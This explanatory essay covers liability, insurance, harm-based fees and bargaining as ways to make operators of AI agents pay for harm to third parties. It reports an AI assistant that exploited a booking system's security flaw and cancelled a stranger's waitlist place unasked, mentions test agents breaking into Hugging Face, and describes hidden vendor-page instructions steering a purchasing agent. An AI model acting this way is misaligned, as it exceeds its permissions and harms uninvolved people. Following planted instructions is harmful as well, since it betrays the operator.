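# Making the operators of AI agents pay for harm to others: liability, insurance and harm-based fees

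## Why does the operator of an AI agent not bear the costs it puts on others?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites, filling in forms, sending messages, spending money and running code. These actions can harm people who had no part in setting the task. Lawsuits for damages, compulsory insurance and taxes set to match the harm are among the known ways to make the people and firms behind an agent pay for it. They rest on an old idea from accident law, that someone who expects to pay for damage takes more care to avoid it.

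An Australian case from August 2026 shows most of the problem at very low stakes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man, whom the press calls Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When Andrew asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that customers could cancel each other's reservations and removed a stranger from the list, which moved him from fourth place to third. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* adds that he asked the agent to undo the damage, but the system returned an error.

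Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports much public scepticism about his story. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, took it seriously enough to publish advice a day after the news broke. ASD (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

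Andrew is the *user*, the person whose goal the agent pursues. He is also the *operator*, the person or firm that puts an agent to work and sets its instructions, permissions and limits (called the "deployer" in EU law). The user and operator are often different. When an airline puts a booking agent on its website, the airline operates it and the passengers use it. The *developer* is the firm that trains the model the agent runs on, in this case Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside an open-source program called OpenClaw. A developer that runs its own agents is also their operator, as OpenAI was when agents in its tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone else the agent affects is a *third party*, here both the gym and the stranger on the waitlist. Andrew got what he asked for, while the loss fell on someone whose interests were not recorded in any signal.

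### Whose interests the reward measures

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a high *reward*. The reward is a number that training tries to maximise. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and they sketch where the reward could come from. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network then computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and its surroundings. For the fitness goal, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports change which measurements the network uses or how much weight it gives them.

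The reward in this scheme depends only on the user's body and the user's opinion, so a stranger's loss affects it only if the user learns of the loss and minds. Andrew did mind, so his feedback would have partly reflected the stranger's loss. Many users would never have noticed the loss, and a few would have been pleased by it.

Silver and Sutton offer a partial answer. An agent that learns from experience could recognise that its behaviour is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress and change course. Its reward could also change in response to such evidence, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This helps when the agent can detect the distress, but someone who drops off a gym waitlist may know only that no place came up. Their proposal also concerns future agents. Nobody trained Andrew's assistant on his heart rate, but his case has a cruder form of the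 same omission, because the instruction covered only his own place in the queue.

Developers can probably add the missing reward signal for flagrant harms. One argument in the discussion around *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, is that a system that can learn that right answers in mathematics are good can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, since feedback on both is easy to get. For less obvious harms, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and spend money on training it away. The people who would benefit are not the developer's customers, so the developer has little incentive to do this.

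### External cost, care and activity

Economists use the term *external cost* for a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that its price does not include. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed such costs using the example of factory smoke. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies the idea to AI in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In his example, someone buys and uses an OpenAI product, and the price does not include the risk to people outside the sale.

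Suppose an operator runs an agent on *q* tasks, which bring a benefit *B(q)*. On each task the operator spends *x* on care. The chance that a task harms a third party is *p(x)*, which falls as care rises, and the harm when it happens is *h*. Counting everybody's gains and losses, the best choice of *q* and *x* makes this as large as possible:

*B(q) − q · [x + p(x) · h]*

An operator who never pays for harm maximises the same expression without the term *p(x) · h*. Care then only adds expense, so the operator does best by taking none. The operator also runs too many tasks. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that such a person continues until a little more of the activity would bring no further benefit, but should stop when the benefit of a little more equals the accident losses it causes. Real operators do take some care, because a reckless agent can also hurt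 its own user, but this gives them no reason to guard against harm that falls only on strangers.

Suppose an agent that books things online has a 1 per cent chance per job of costing a stranger $200, an expected harm of $2. A confirmation step, in which the user approves each action that affects another customer, costs 50 cents of the user's time and cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, or 20 cents of expected harm. A job then costs society 70 cents with the step and $2 without it. An operator who doesn't pay for harm skips the step, and also runs jobs that are worth only 30 cents to him but cost strangers $2 on average. Whether to add the step is a choice about the *care level*, which is how cautiously someone does something. The number of jobs he runs is the *activity level*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) uses the example of driving, where care is how fast someone drives and activity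 is whether they drive at all.

Under *negligence*, one of the two main liability rules, the operator pays for harm only if he failed to take reasonable care. If a court regards the confirmation step as reasonable care, he will add it, since 50 cents is less than $2. He then owes nothing for the remaining 20 cents of harm, so he will run a job worth 60 cents to him even though its full cost is 70 cents. Under *strict liability*, the other main rule, he pays for the harm however careful he was. He still adds the step, but he turns down the 60-cent job because he would now bear the full 70 cents.

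All of this assumes that victims find the operator and collect. An operator responds to his *expected liability*, the probability that he has to pay multiplied by the amount. If one victim in ten works out what happened, skipping the step costs him 20 cents a job in expected damages. That is less than the 50 cents the step costs, so he skips it under either rule.

A victim may also be unable to collect damages if the defendant is *judgment-proof*, meaning he has too few assets to pay what he may owe. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank, whose agent could destroy $50 million worth of hospital records, stands to lose only $100,000. Insurance can provide more money to pay the claim, but it creates *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. An operator whose policy covers every claim for a flat premium has little reason to keep paying for the confirmation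 step.

### Why agents widen the gap

This theory applies just as well to a delivery firm whose vans block the pavement, but agents make it harder to work out who should pay. The Next Web quotes the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney on the gym case: "Software is not a legal person". Only a legal person can be liable, which leaves the many people and firms involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

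Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a manufacturer that lets an agent reorder supplies. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and buys at 20 per cent above the market price forty times before the monthly review. The manufacturer bears the cost of overpaying, but the rival loses sales even though it had no part in the purchases. The vendor's page, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders and the slow review all contributed, so apportioning the harm requires a record of what the agent read and did. The harm is also larger than a clerk would cause by misreading the page once, because the agent repeats the error until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

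The same book models what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without human review, given that review costs money and unreviewed errors lead to further errors. With its illustrative parameters, an organisation should leave about 8 per cent of actions unreviewed if the expected harm from each is 80 per cent of the cost of reviewing it, and 78 per cent if the harm is roughly a third of that cost. The model assumes that the organisation counts all the harm. If an operator in the first case bore only about two-fifths of the harm and strangers bore the rest, its own expected loss would be about a third of the review cost, and it would find it cheapest to leave about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed instead of 8. Nobody has measured these parameters for a real deployment, so only the direction and steepness of the effect are informative.

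Giving users control of their agents does not solve the problem either. *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses a formal model to compare user control with control by the online platform on which the agents act. In the model, user control strengthens the incentive to invest in agents but generally leaves too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties, because whoever invests in the agent gets only a negotiated share of the value of lower risk. Payments between the parties, liability or certification would have to provide the missing incentive.

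### Ways of charging, and the alternative

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts methods of deterring harm by the type of sanction, when they act and who enforces them. For charges on the operators of AI agents, the most useful questions are when the payment is due and who receives it.

| Instrument | When the operator pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Damages under negligence or strict liability | After harm | The victim |
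| Punitive damages (a sum on top of the victim's loss) | After harm | Usually the victim |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Before harm, as a premium | An insurer, which later pays the victim |
| Harm-based fee | Before harm if the fee is on risk, after it if the fee is on harm | The state |
| Regulatory fine | After a breach of a rule, with or without harm | The state |
| Bargained payment | Usually before harm | The people who agree to bear the cost |

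A *harm-based fee*, which economists also call a Pigouvian tax, is a charge equal to the external cost of an activity. Calculating that cost is a separate problem. An operator who has paid in advance cannot escape payment by going bankrupt, but whoever sets the amount has to estimate the risk, while a court that sits afterwards can look at what happened. A victim who stands to collect has a reason to find out who did the damage, whereas if the money goes to the state, an agency has to investigate. On AXRP, Weil says the choice between a lawsuit and a tax depends on how concentrated the harm is. He would use a lawsuit for a pedestrian hit by a driver and a gasoline tax for the driver's exhaust, since everyone who breathes it could hardly sue.

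A *constraint*, by contrast, is a limit the agent must respect whatever reward it would gain by breaking it. "Never cancel a booking that belongs to someone else" would have protected the stranger whether or not Andrew feared a lawsuit. After the incident, ASD advised constraining agents by avoiding giving them broad access and having a person review and approve what they do. Developers also build in limits. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject such behaviour, and that nobody had specified which Claude model Andrew was running.

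A charge on the operator affects the agent only indirectly. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that incentive pay, the usual way to keep a human agent in line, does not work on an artificial agent because it has no interests of its own. The charge must first worry the operator. The operator must then change the agent's instructions or permissions, or press the developer to change its training, and the agent's behaviour must change as a result. The extent to which all this happens is the charge's *pass-through*, which could range from nil to complete.

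Somebody has to think of a constraint before it can be built into an agent. Weil's main argument for liability over detailed regulation is that the government need not know which steps make a system safe, because liability leaves that problem to the companies with the expertise. The same argument favors liability over built-in constraints. Nobody would have written a rule about gym waitlists before August 2026, and a rule broad enough to cover every case, such as a ban on burdening anyone in any way, would stop an agent from even emailing a supplier for a quote. A price on harm lets the operator go ahead when the benefit is worth the harm.

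Whether charging operators is sound policy therefore depends on whether the charge can replace constraints on the agent, given how much of its effect may be lost before it reaches the agent. It also depends on how charging handles harms that are very small for each victim and harms that are very large. A *diffuse harm* may be large in total while each victim's share is too small to sue over, as when many agents take gym waitlist places from many people. An *uninsurable harm* is so large that no firm or insurer could pay the damages. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people.

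## How large should the charge for a harm be, and when should it be paid?

The usual answer to how large the charge should be comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. In one of his examples of external costs, a landowner preserves game, and rabbits from his land overrun the next farm. In another, a landowner builds a factory in a residential district and spoils the neighbouring sites. The last pound they invest earns more for them than it adds to the national income, so they invest too much. Pigou wrote that the state can remove this gap by taxing the activity.

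To close the gap exactly, the tax has to equal it. The rule now named after Pigou therefore charges each unit of an activity for the damage that one more unit does to outsiders. That can differ a lot from the average damage. If a clinic's booking site can handle nine agents but crashes when a tenth is added, the average damage per agent is a tenth of the cost of the crash, but whoever is deciding whether to add the tenth agent should take the whole cost into account.

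Pigou gave examples rather than a formula, and they include payment both before and after the harm. British motorists paid a petrol duty and a licence tax in advance, however gently they drove, and the proceeds went to the roads that their cars wore out. Under the National Insurance Act, payment came after people had fallen ill. When a district had an exceptionally high sickness rate, employers, local authorities or water companies could have to pay the extra expense, but only if their neglect had caused it.

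Some losses to outsiders should not be included in the charge. When a new process makes a product cheaper, the owners of the old machinery lose money, but Pigou pointed out that buyers gain as much from the lower price. By the same reasoning, when an agent finds its user a cheaper supplier, the operator should owe the old supplier nothing for the lost business. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that replacing workers with AI is not in itself an external cost, although it can have wider effects that are, such as a fall in the payroll taxes that fund support for the unemployed.

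### A fee in advance or damages afterwards

Suppose an operator runs an agent that clears unused files from servers which several firms share. One task in 1,000 deletes something that belongs to another firm, causing a loss of $5,000, so the expected harm is $5 a task. Checking who owns each file costs $2 a task and cuts the chance of a wrong deletion to one in 10,000, which reduces the expected harm to $0.50. The combined cost to the operator and the other firms is therefore $5.00 a task without the check and $2.50 with it.

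A harm-based fee under Pigou's rule would be $5 for an unchecked task and $0.50 for a checked one. Strict liability costs the operator the same on average. In 1,000 unchecked tasks, the operator pays nothing for 999 and $5,000 for the one that goes wrong, which averages $5 per task. An operator with 100,000 unchecked tasks a year can expect to pay about $500,000 either way.

Setting the fee takes more information than applying strict liability. The agency must estimate the chance of a wrong deletion with and without the check, and must be able to see which tasks the operator checked. If it can't see this and charges a flat $5 a task, the check adds $2 to the operator's costs and saves him nothing, so he skips it. He also turns down tasks worth between $2.50 and $5, which would be worth doing with the check. A court applying strict liability needs to know only that the agent deleted the file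 and how large the loss was.

Under negligence, the court also has to decide whether a reasonable operator would have used the check. In this case a reasonable operator would have, since the check costs $2 and prevents $4.50 of expected harm.

| Rule | Operator's expected cost per task without the check | With the check | Does he buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2.00 | No |
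| Strict liability, every harm traced | $5.00 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Negligence, every harm traced | $5.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Strict liability, one harm in five traced | $1.00 | $2.10 | No |
| Strict liability, one in five traced, damages multiplied by five | $5.00 | $2.50 | Yes |

As with the agent that books things online, the operator runs more tasks under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a task worth $2.20 to him costs him $2.00, so he runs it, although the 50 cents of expected harm to other firms leaves society 30 cents worse off. Under strict liability, the task costs him $2.50, so he turns it down, which is the efficient decision.

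### When most harms go untraced

The firm that lost the file may never learn which of a dozen agents deleted it. If victims trace one harm in five, the $2 check saves the operator only $0.90 a task in expected damages, so he stops buying it. He would keep buying it only if victims traced at least 44 per cent of harms.

The law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave the standard remedy in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). The court should divide the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it:

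*damages = h / p*

With a harm *h* of $5,000 and a probability *p* of one in five, damages are $25,000. The operator then expects to pay $5,000 for each harm he causes, as he would if victims always found him, and the check is worth buying again. The multiplier depends on the chance of escaping liability. An operator who causes an outrageous harm in full view needs no multiplier to deter him, while one who causes a dull harm that nobody can trace needs a large one. (Weil would use punitive damages for another purpose, to charge for disasters that an agent risked but did not cause.)

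In this example, a multiplier of three would be enough to make the operator buy the check. But his cost per checked task would then be $2.30 instead of $2.50, so he would run tasks worth $2.40 that he ought to refuse. Only the full multiplier leads him both to take the right amount of care and to run the right number of tasks.

Courts cannot directly observe *p*, the chance that a harm is traced to the operator, because untraced harms never reach them. It can also change. An award of $25,000 for a $5,000 loss gives victims a reason to investigate. If they come to trace two harms in five while courts still multiply by five, the operator expects to pay $10 for an unchecked task that does $5 of harm on average. An operator can also lower *p* by keeping poor logs. If he halves his own chance of being found and courts keep using the average for all operators, his expected liability halves too.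 A multiplier therefore works best if operators have a duty to keep records of what the agent did, or if those who don't keep them face a higher multiplier.

### A price or a cap

Fees and damages put a price on harm and let operators decide how much of it to avoid. A regulator could instead limit the quantity of harm, for instance by capping the number of wrong deletions across all operators. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when each approach is better. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every cap there is a price that leads to the same result. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure how much avoiding harm costs.

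Suppose the regulator estimates that avoiding the 100th deletion each month costs operators $5,000, and that this cost rises by $50 with each deletion avoided. All these costs could turn out to be $1,000 higher or $1,000 lower, with equal probability. Each deletion does $5,000 of damage however many there are. If the regulator charges $5,000 per deletion, operators avoid 80 deletions if costs are high and 120 if they are low. Both numbers are right, since in each case operators stop where avoiding one more would cost more than the damage. An order to avoid exactly 100 wastes $10,000 in either case. If costs are high, operators have to avoid 20 deletions that cost more to avoid than the damage they would do, and if costs are low, 20 deletions that were worth avoiding still happen.

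Now suppose the damage gets worse as deletions pile up, because backups run out and the firms affected can't cover for one another. Avoiding the 100th deletion still prevents $5,000 of damage, but each deletion avoided prevents $200 less than the one before. The right number to avoid is now 96 if avoidance is expensive and 104 if it is cheap. A price of $5,000 still leads operators to avoid 80 or 120, which either way costs society $32,000 compared with the ideal, while an order to avoid 100 costs only $2,000.

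Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a price over a quantity as

*Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)*

*C″* is how fast the cost of avoiding one more harm rises ($50 in the example), and *B″* is how fast the benefit of avoiding one more changes (zero in the first case, −$200 in the second). *σ²* is the uncertainty about costs, measured as the average squared error ($1,000 squared). The formula gives +$10,000 and −$30,000, matching the figures above. It treats both slopes as constant near the best quantity. A price is better than a cap when the cost of avoidance rises faster than the benefit falls, and worse when it rises more slowly. Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is pollution around the level that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Among agent harms, a price suits isolated accidents such as deleted files, while a cap suits automated requests to a shared system that works until it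 suddenly crashes.

Weitzman found that uncertainty about the damage hurts charges and caps equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. So not knowing how harmful agents will turn out to be is not, on its own, a reason to prefer caps to charges.

The number of operators matters more. With a single price, the operators who can avoid harm most cheaply do most of the avoiding, whereas with separate caps a regulator has to guess the right cap for each operator. The advantage of a price therefore grows with the number of independent operators. It grows much less if all operators have similar costs, which may well be the case with agents, since thousands of operators build on models from a few developers, and a new safety feature in one model changes the costs of everyone who uses it.

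Prices can also fail badly when the cost of avoiding each further harm hardly rises. Every ownership check in the file-clearing example costs $2, so an operator buys checks for all his tasks if the charge per wrong deletion is above about $2,220 and for none if it is below. An agency that underestimated the damage and set the charge at $2,000 would get no checks. Weitzman concluded that planners who most want to avoid very bad mistakes will often prefer to set quantities rather than prices.

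He compares a fixed price with a fixed quantity, whereas court damages vary with the harm that actually occurred. If one operator caused all the deletions in the second case and paid for the whole loss, he would avoid 96 or 104 of them without anyone telling him the number. This is an advantage of collecting after the harm, although it shrinks when many operators contribute to the same pile-up and a court has to split the loss among them. The basic rule also applies when harm crosses borders. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, considers several jurisdictions that respond to each other's policies, and finds that each should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing its own two slopes, provided their uncertainties are independent.

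### When developers and the public disagree about the risk

So far the operator has known the odds, but suppose he believes one unchecked task in 10,000 goes wrong when the true figure is one in 1,000. Even under strict liability with perfect tracing, he expects to pay $0.50 a task and thinks a $2 check would save him only $0.45, so he doesn't buy it. He will probably learn the true rate from the bills after a few thousand tasks, but if the harm is rarer and larger, he may learn it too late.

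*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem. A developer can release an AI system to everyone at once, or sell it to a limited group in the first of two periods, learn something about its risks, and then either release it fully or withdraw it. An operator faces the same choice when it can try out a new agent on a few customers before giving it to all of them. In the model, every user imposes some harm on every household. The developer is more optimistic about this harm than society is, and the regulator cannot observe how much more.

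Write *v* for what a household will pay to use the system, *N* for the number of households, and *d* for the harm that society expects one user to cause each household. The developer feels a share *χ* of a household's harm itself. Society gains from release if

*v ≥ (N + χ) · d*

An unregulated developer releases if *v ≥ χ · d′*, where *d′* is its own lower estimate. When *χ* is zero, it will release anything that people will buy.

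Suppose the state charges the developer afterwards for all the harm that households suffered. The developer then compares *v* with *(N + χ) · d′*. If *d′* equals *d*, this is the correct test, and the developer also chooses the right amount of trial use. If *d′* is smaller, the developer expects too small a bill and releases systems that society would hold back. If it believes there is no risk, the threat of paying has no effect on it.

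Charging in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, avoids this problem for the decision on full release, because the developer owes the money whatever it believes. (If the developer bears some of the harm itself, the exact fee also needs a small correction for its beliefs.) But an optimistic developer still overvalues running a trial, because it expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release. It therefore sells to more people during the trial than would be best for society, and those sales do harm too. A fee could correct this only if it depended on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer asked about its beliefs would understate its optimism to pay less. With a simple tax per user, the regulator can at best get the size of trials right on average across developers, so the tax is too lax for some and too strict for others.

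Guerreiro and colleagues prefer approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or orders a trial with a maximum number of users. After seeing the trial's results, it either permits full release or orders withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the best one and so goes up to the limit. If a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a trial serves no purpose and the regulator either allows the release or forbids it.

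In a revised version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also consider a developer that cannot pay more than it earned from sales in the same period. Charges after the harm then fail even when everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage above that limit. Charges in advance still lead to the right decision on full release but not on the trial, while two-stage approval still works for both. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a trial meant to reveal risks. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, which fits the paper's prediction that a developer will run a trial without being required to if it bears enough of the harm.

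The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so it assumes the developer is wrong whenever the two disagree. If the developer is optimistic because it knows its own system better, the same approval process would block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that damages after the harm work well where developers know much more than regulators and the two sides do not disagree much. They also show that a tax could match approval exactly if it jumped to take all the developer's revenue whenever the developer exceeded the permitted number of users, but such a tax is effectively a cap on users. The model does show that making someone pay for harm cannot correct a mistaken belief that the harm won't happen. On AXRP, Weil proposes to address the same problem by making developers buy insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious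 company, also has to be persuaded that the system is safe.

### What a fee could be levied on

A fee charged in advance also needs a unit to charge for. On AXRP, Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, says that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure the tons and charge for each. Suing over climate damage is nearly hopeless, because everyone in the world contributed to it. He thinks a particular AI system usually harms particular people, who know whom to sue, but no unit of AI does a uniform amount of harm. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in how carefully their developers made them safe, and a tax on size would charge both the same. He wants to tax "misalignment" rather than AI in general, and liability does that by charging only for systems that cause harm. He adds that a regulator able to measure a system's risk well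 enough to tax it before release could instead decide whether to allow the release, although a tax might still help when the benefits are uncertain.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* makes the most detailed case on the other side. It goes through the things that a government could actually measure:

| What the fee is charged on | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water at data centres | Training and use of models | The same litre or kilowatt-hour does different damage in different places |
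| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or spending on AI services | Use of models bought from others | Misses the training of new models and favours firms that build their own |
| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres |
| Profits above a threshold | The firms that gain most from AI | Does not distinguish harmful from harmless uses |

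Charges like these have practical advantages. Tax offices already know how to assess, collect and audit payments, and firms already employ people to file tax returns. In the United States, a tax can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other laws need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

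But every base in the table is a poor measure of the harm an agent's actions cause. Suppose a file-clearing task uses 100,000 tokens and the government charges $5 per 100,000, which is right on average for unchecked tasks. If a second model uses 40,000 tokens to carry out the ownership check, the fee on that task rises from $5 to $7, although the check removes nine-tenths of the expected harm. The operator would pay $2 more in fees for being careful, on top of the cost of the check.

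*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers, as one possible fix, reducing the tax for systems that score well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy. This could reward operators for taking care, but only in the ways the tests measure, and firms might learn to pass the tests while changing little else. The paper also questions whether governments should tax privacy loss and discrimination at all, since a tax could suggest that some amount of either is acceptable as long as someone pays for it.

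The disagreement with Weil is therefore smaller than it looks. A fee on electricity or water suits the damage that data centres do to their neighbours, because that damage rises with metered use and has no single victim or culprit. Liability suits cases such as an agent deleting a firm's files. A fee per action could come close to Pigou's rule where actions can be counted and each does roughly the same small harm, as with automated requests to other people's websites. For harms that a meter cannot track, the paper's stronger argument for taxing AI is the revenue, which could pay for the audits, incident reports and investigators needed to trace harm to its source. If that spending raised the share of harms traced in the file-clearing example from one in five to one in two, strict liability with ordinary damages would be enough to make the check worth buying.

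## Can operators and the people they affect bargain instead?

Fees and damages both require an official to put a figure on the harm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved can sometimes do better by making a deal. He pointed out that protecting one side from harm also harms the other. Straying cattle damage a neighbour's crops, but a rule against letting them stray harms the rancher. For Coase, the important question is which side can avoid the loss at lower cost, and that is not always the side that seems to have caused it.

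Suppose an operator's shopping agents check the prices on a small retailer's website thousands of times a day. The operator makes $900 a month from this, but the extra traffic slows the site and costs the retailer $600 a month in lost sales. The operator could prevent the damage by checking less often, which would cost it $350 a month. The retailer could also prevent it, for $200 a month, by publishing its prices in a separate data feed for agents.

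The feed is the cheapest solution. If the law lets the agents visit freely, the retailer builds the feed, because $200 is less than $600. If the law gives the retailer a right to be free of the burden, the operator offers the retailer between $200 and $350 to build the feed, since slowing the agents down would cost $350. The retailer builds the feed in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it. If the feed cost $500 instead, slowing the agents down would be the cheapest solution, and the two sides would settle on that whichever of them held the right.

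| Cost of a feed | Who holds the right | What happens if they can bargain freely | What happens if they cannot bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Operator | Retailer builds the feed | Retailer builds the feed |
| $200 | Retailer | Operator pays retailer $200–350 to build the feed | Operator slows its agents, at $350 |
| $500 | Operator | Retailer pays operator $350–500 to slow its agents | Retailer builds the feed, at $500 |
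| $500 | Retailer | Operator slows its agents | Operator slows its agents |

Economists call this result the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. The second row of the table also shows a drawback of strict liability. A retailer who collects damages for every lost sale has no reason to build a $200 feed, so without a deal the operator spends $350 on a problem the retailer could have solved for $200.

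Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. Agents strain most of the conditions that the theorem depends on:

| Condition | How agents strain it |
|---|---|
| The law says who holds the right | Courts have only begun to decide whether a site may turn away an agent that its own customer sent |
| The parties can find each other | An agent working through a user's browser can look like the user |
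| They can talk before the harm happens | Andrew's assistant removed a stranger from the gym waitlist before anyone could make an offer |
| A deal costs less to make than it is worth | One operator's agents may cost thousands of sites a few cents each |
| Each side can hold the other to the deal | Someone has to record what the agent did |

The theorem also requires each side to know roughly what a deal is worth to the other. That is hard for people too, and AI may not make it much easier.

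### Consent or a set payment

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways the law can protect a right. Under a *consent rule* (the paper's "property rule"), anyone who wants what you have must offer a price that you accept. Under a *payment rule* (its "liability rule"), they can take it without asking if they pay an amount that a court or agency sets. A neighbour who wants your house needs your consent, but a government that wants to put a road through it can usually take it by paying the assessed value. The paper adds that the law forbids the sale of some things even by a willing seller.

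Payment rules are useful when getting consent is impractical, as it is for a driver who can't ask everyone he might run into. Consent rules are useful when outsiders would misjudge what something is worth to its owner. A house, for example, may be worth far more to its owner than its market price.

Ordinary damages are a payment rule. An operator who pays $5,000 for each file its agent wrongly deletes may keep deleting files as long as this is profitable. That is tolerable for accidents, but some acts shouldn't be allowed just because the operator pays damages. If Andrew valued the stranger's place on the waitlist at $30 and the stranger valued it at $10, a payment rule would let the assistant take it for $10 and count the result as a gain of $20. It would also let an agent read a stranger's private messages whenever its user would gain more than a court would award.

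Calabresi and Melamed argued that if thieves only had to pay for what they took, they could force any owner to sell, so criminal law adds a penalty beyond the value of the goods to make people ask first. A damages multiplier, which only makes up for untraced harms, still lets an operator act without consent if it pays, on average, for the full harm. For acts that require consent, the operator should face a sanction large enough that acting without it is never profitable, or the agent should have a constraint against acting without it.

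### Would AI agents make bargaining cheap?

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI could remove much of the cost that keeps people from bargaining. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. In one example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street, and a delivery lorry's agent compares this price with the cost of another route. A neighbour in labour pays nothing to get through. The agents of 10,000 residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, likewise writes that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners,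 negotiating and enforcing agreements.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. But they do not expect efficient markets to follow automatically. Even if each person has good reason to use an agent, the overall result may get worse, especially when agents impose costs on each other or one side knows more than the other. Congestion is one of their examples. A reader's reply to Krier's essay gives another from hiring. The effort of applying used to help employers judge who was a good match, but AI makes it trivial to send out tailored CVs, so judging is now harder.

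Bluffing can also block deals, even when negotiating takes little time or effort. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if each side alone knows what the deal is worth to it, their possible values overlap, both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. Suppose access to a site is worth anything from $0 to $100 a month to an operator and costs the site anything from $0 to $100, with every figure equally likely. A deal is worthwhile if the operator's value exceeds the site's cost, which happens half the time. Under the best possible procedure, they make a deal only if the difference is at least $25, which happens 28 per cent of the time. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 per cent of the possible gains. To do better, agents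 would have to prove what a deal is worth, not just negotiate faster. A site's agent could show audited server bills, but an operator's willingness to pay is much harder to prove.

Bluffing gets worse when many people must agree. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the number of people who must consent grows. To address this, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners facing a property developer each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners gain nothing by exaggerating, because they all receive the same price and a high claim could prevent the deal.

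This works only for owners who cannot change the common price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, and the developer would pay up to $90,000 in total. A common price acceptable to all three must be at least $20,000. If the third owner claims to need $25,000, all three receive $25,000, the project still goes ahead because the total is within the developer's limit, and she gains $5,000 by exaggerating. Krier proposes two further safeguards. Owners would pay a tax on whatever value they claim, which discourages exaggeration but also charges people who really do value their homes highly. Any group that vetoes a project would have to reimburse everyone who loses from the veto. That would probably stop most hold-outs, but it gives up the consent rule, since owners could no longer refuse for free.

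Krier's essay barely discusses threats. If the law lets agents visit freely and the retailer would pay up to $500 a month for relief, someone with no interest in its prices could generate the same traffic just to collect the money. Agents are cheap to run, so this kind of extortion would be cheap too. A right to refuse the traffic would prevent it, so the initial assignment of rights affects whether extortion is possible as well as who pays. Krier would begin with the rights that centuries of law have established and leave changes to democratic politics.

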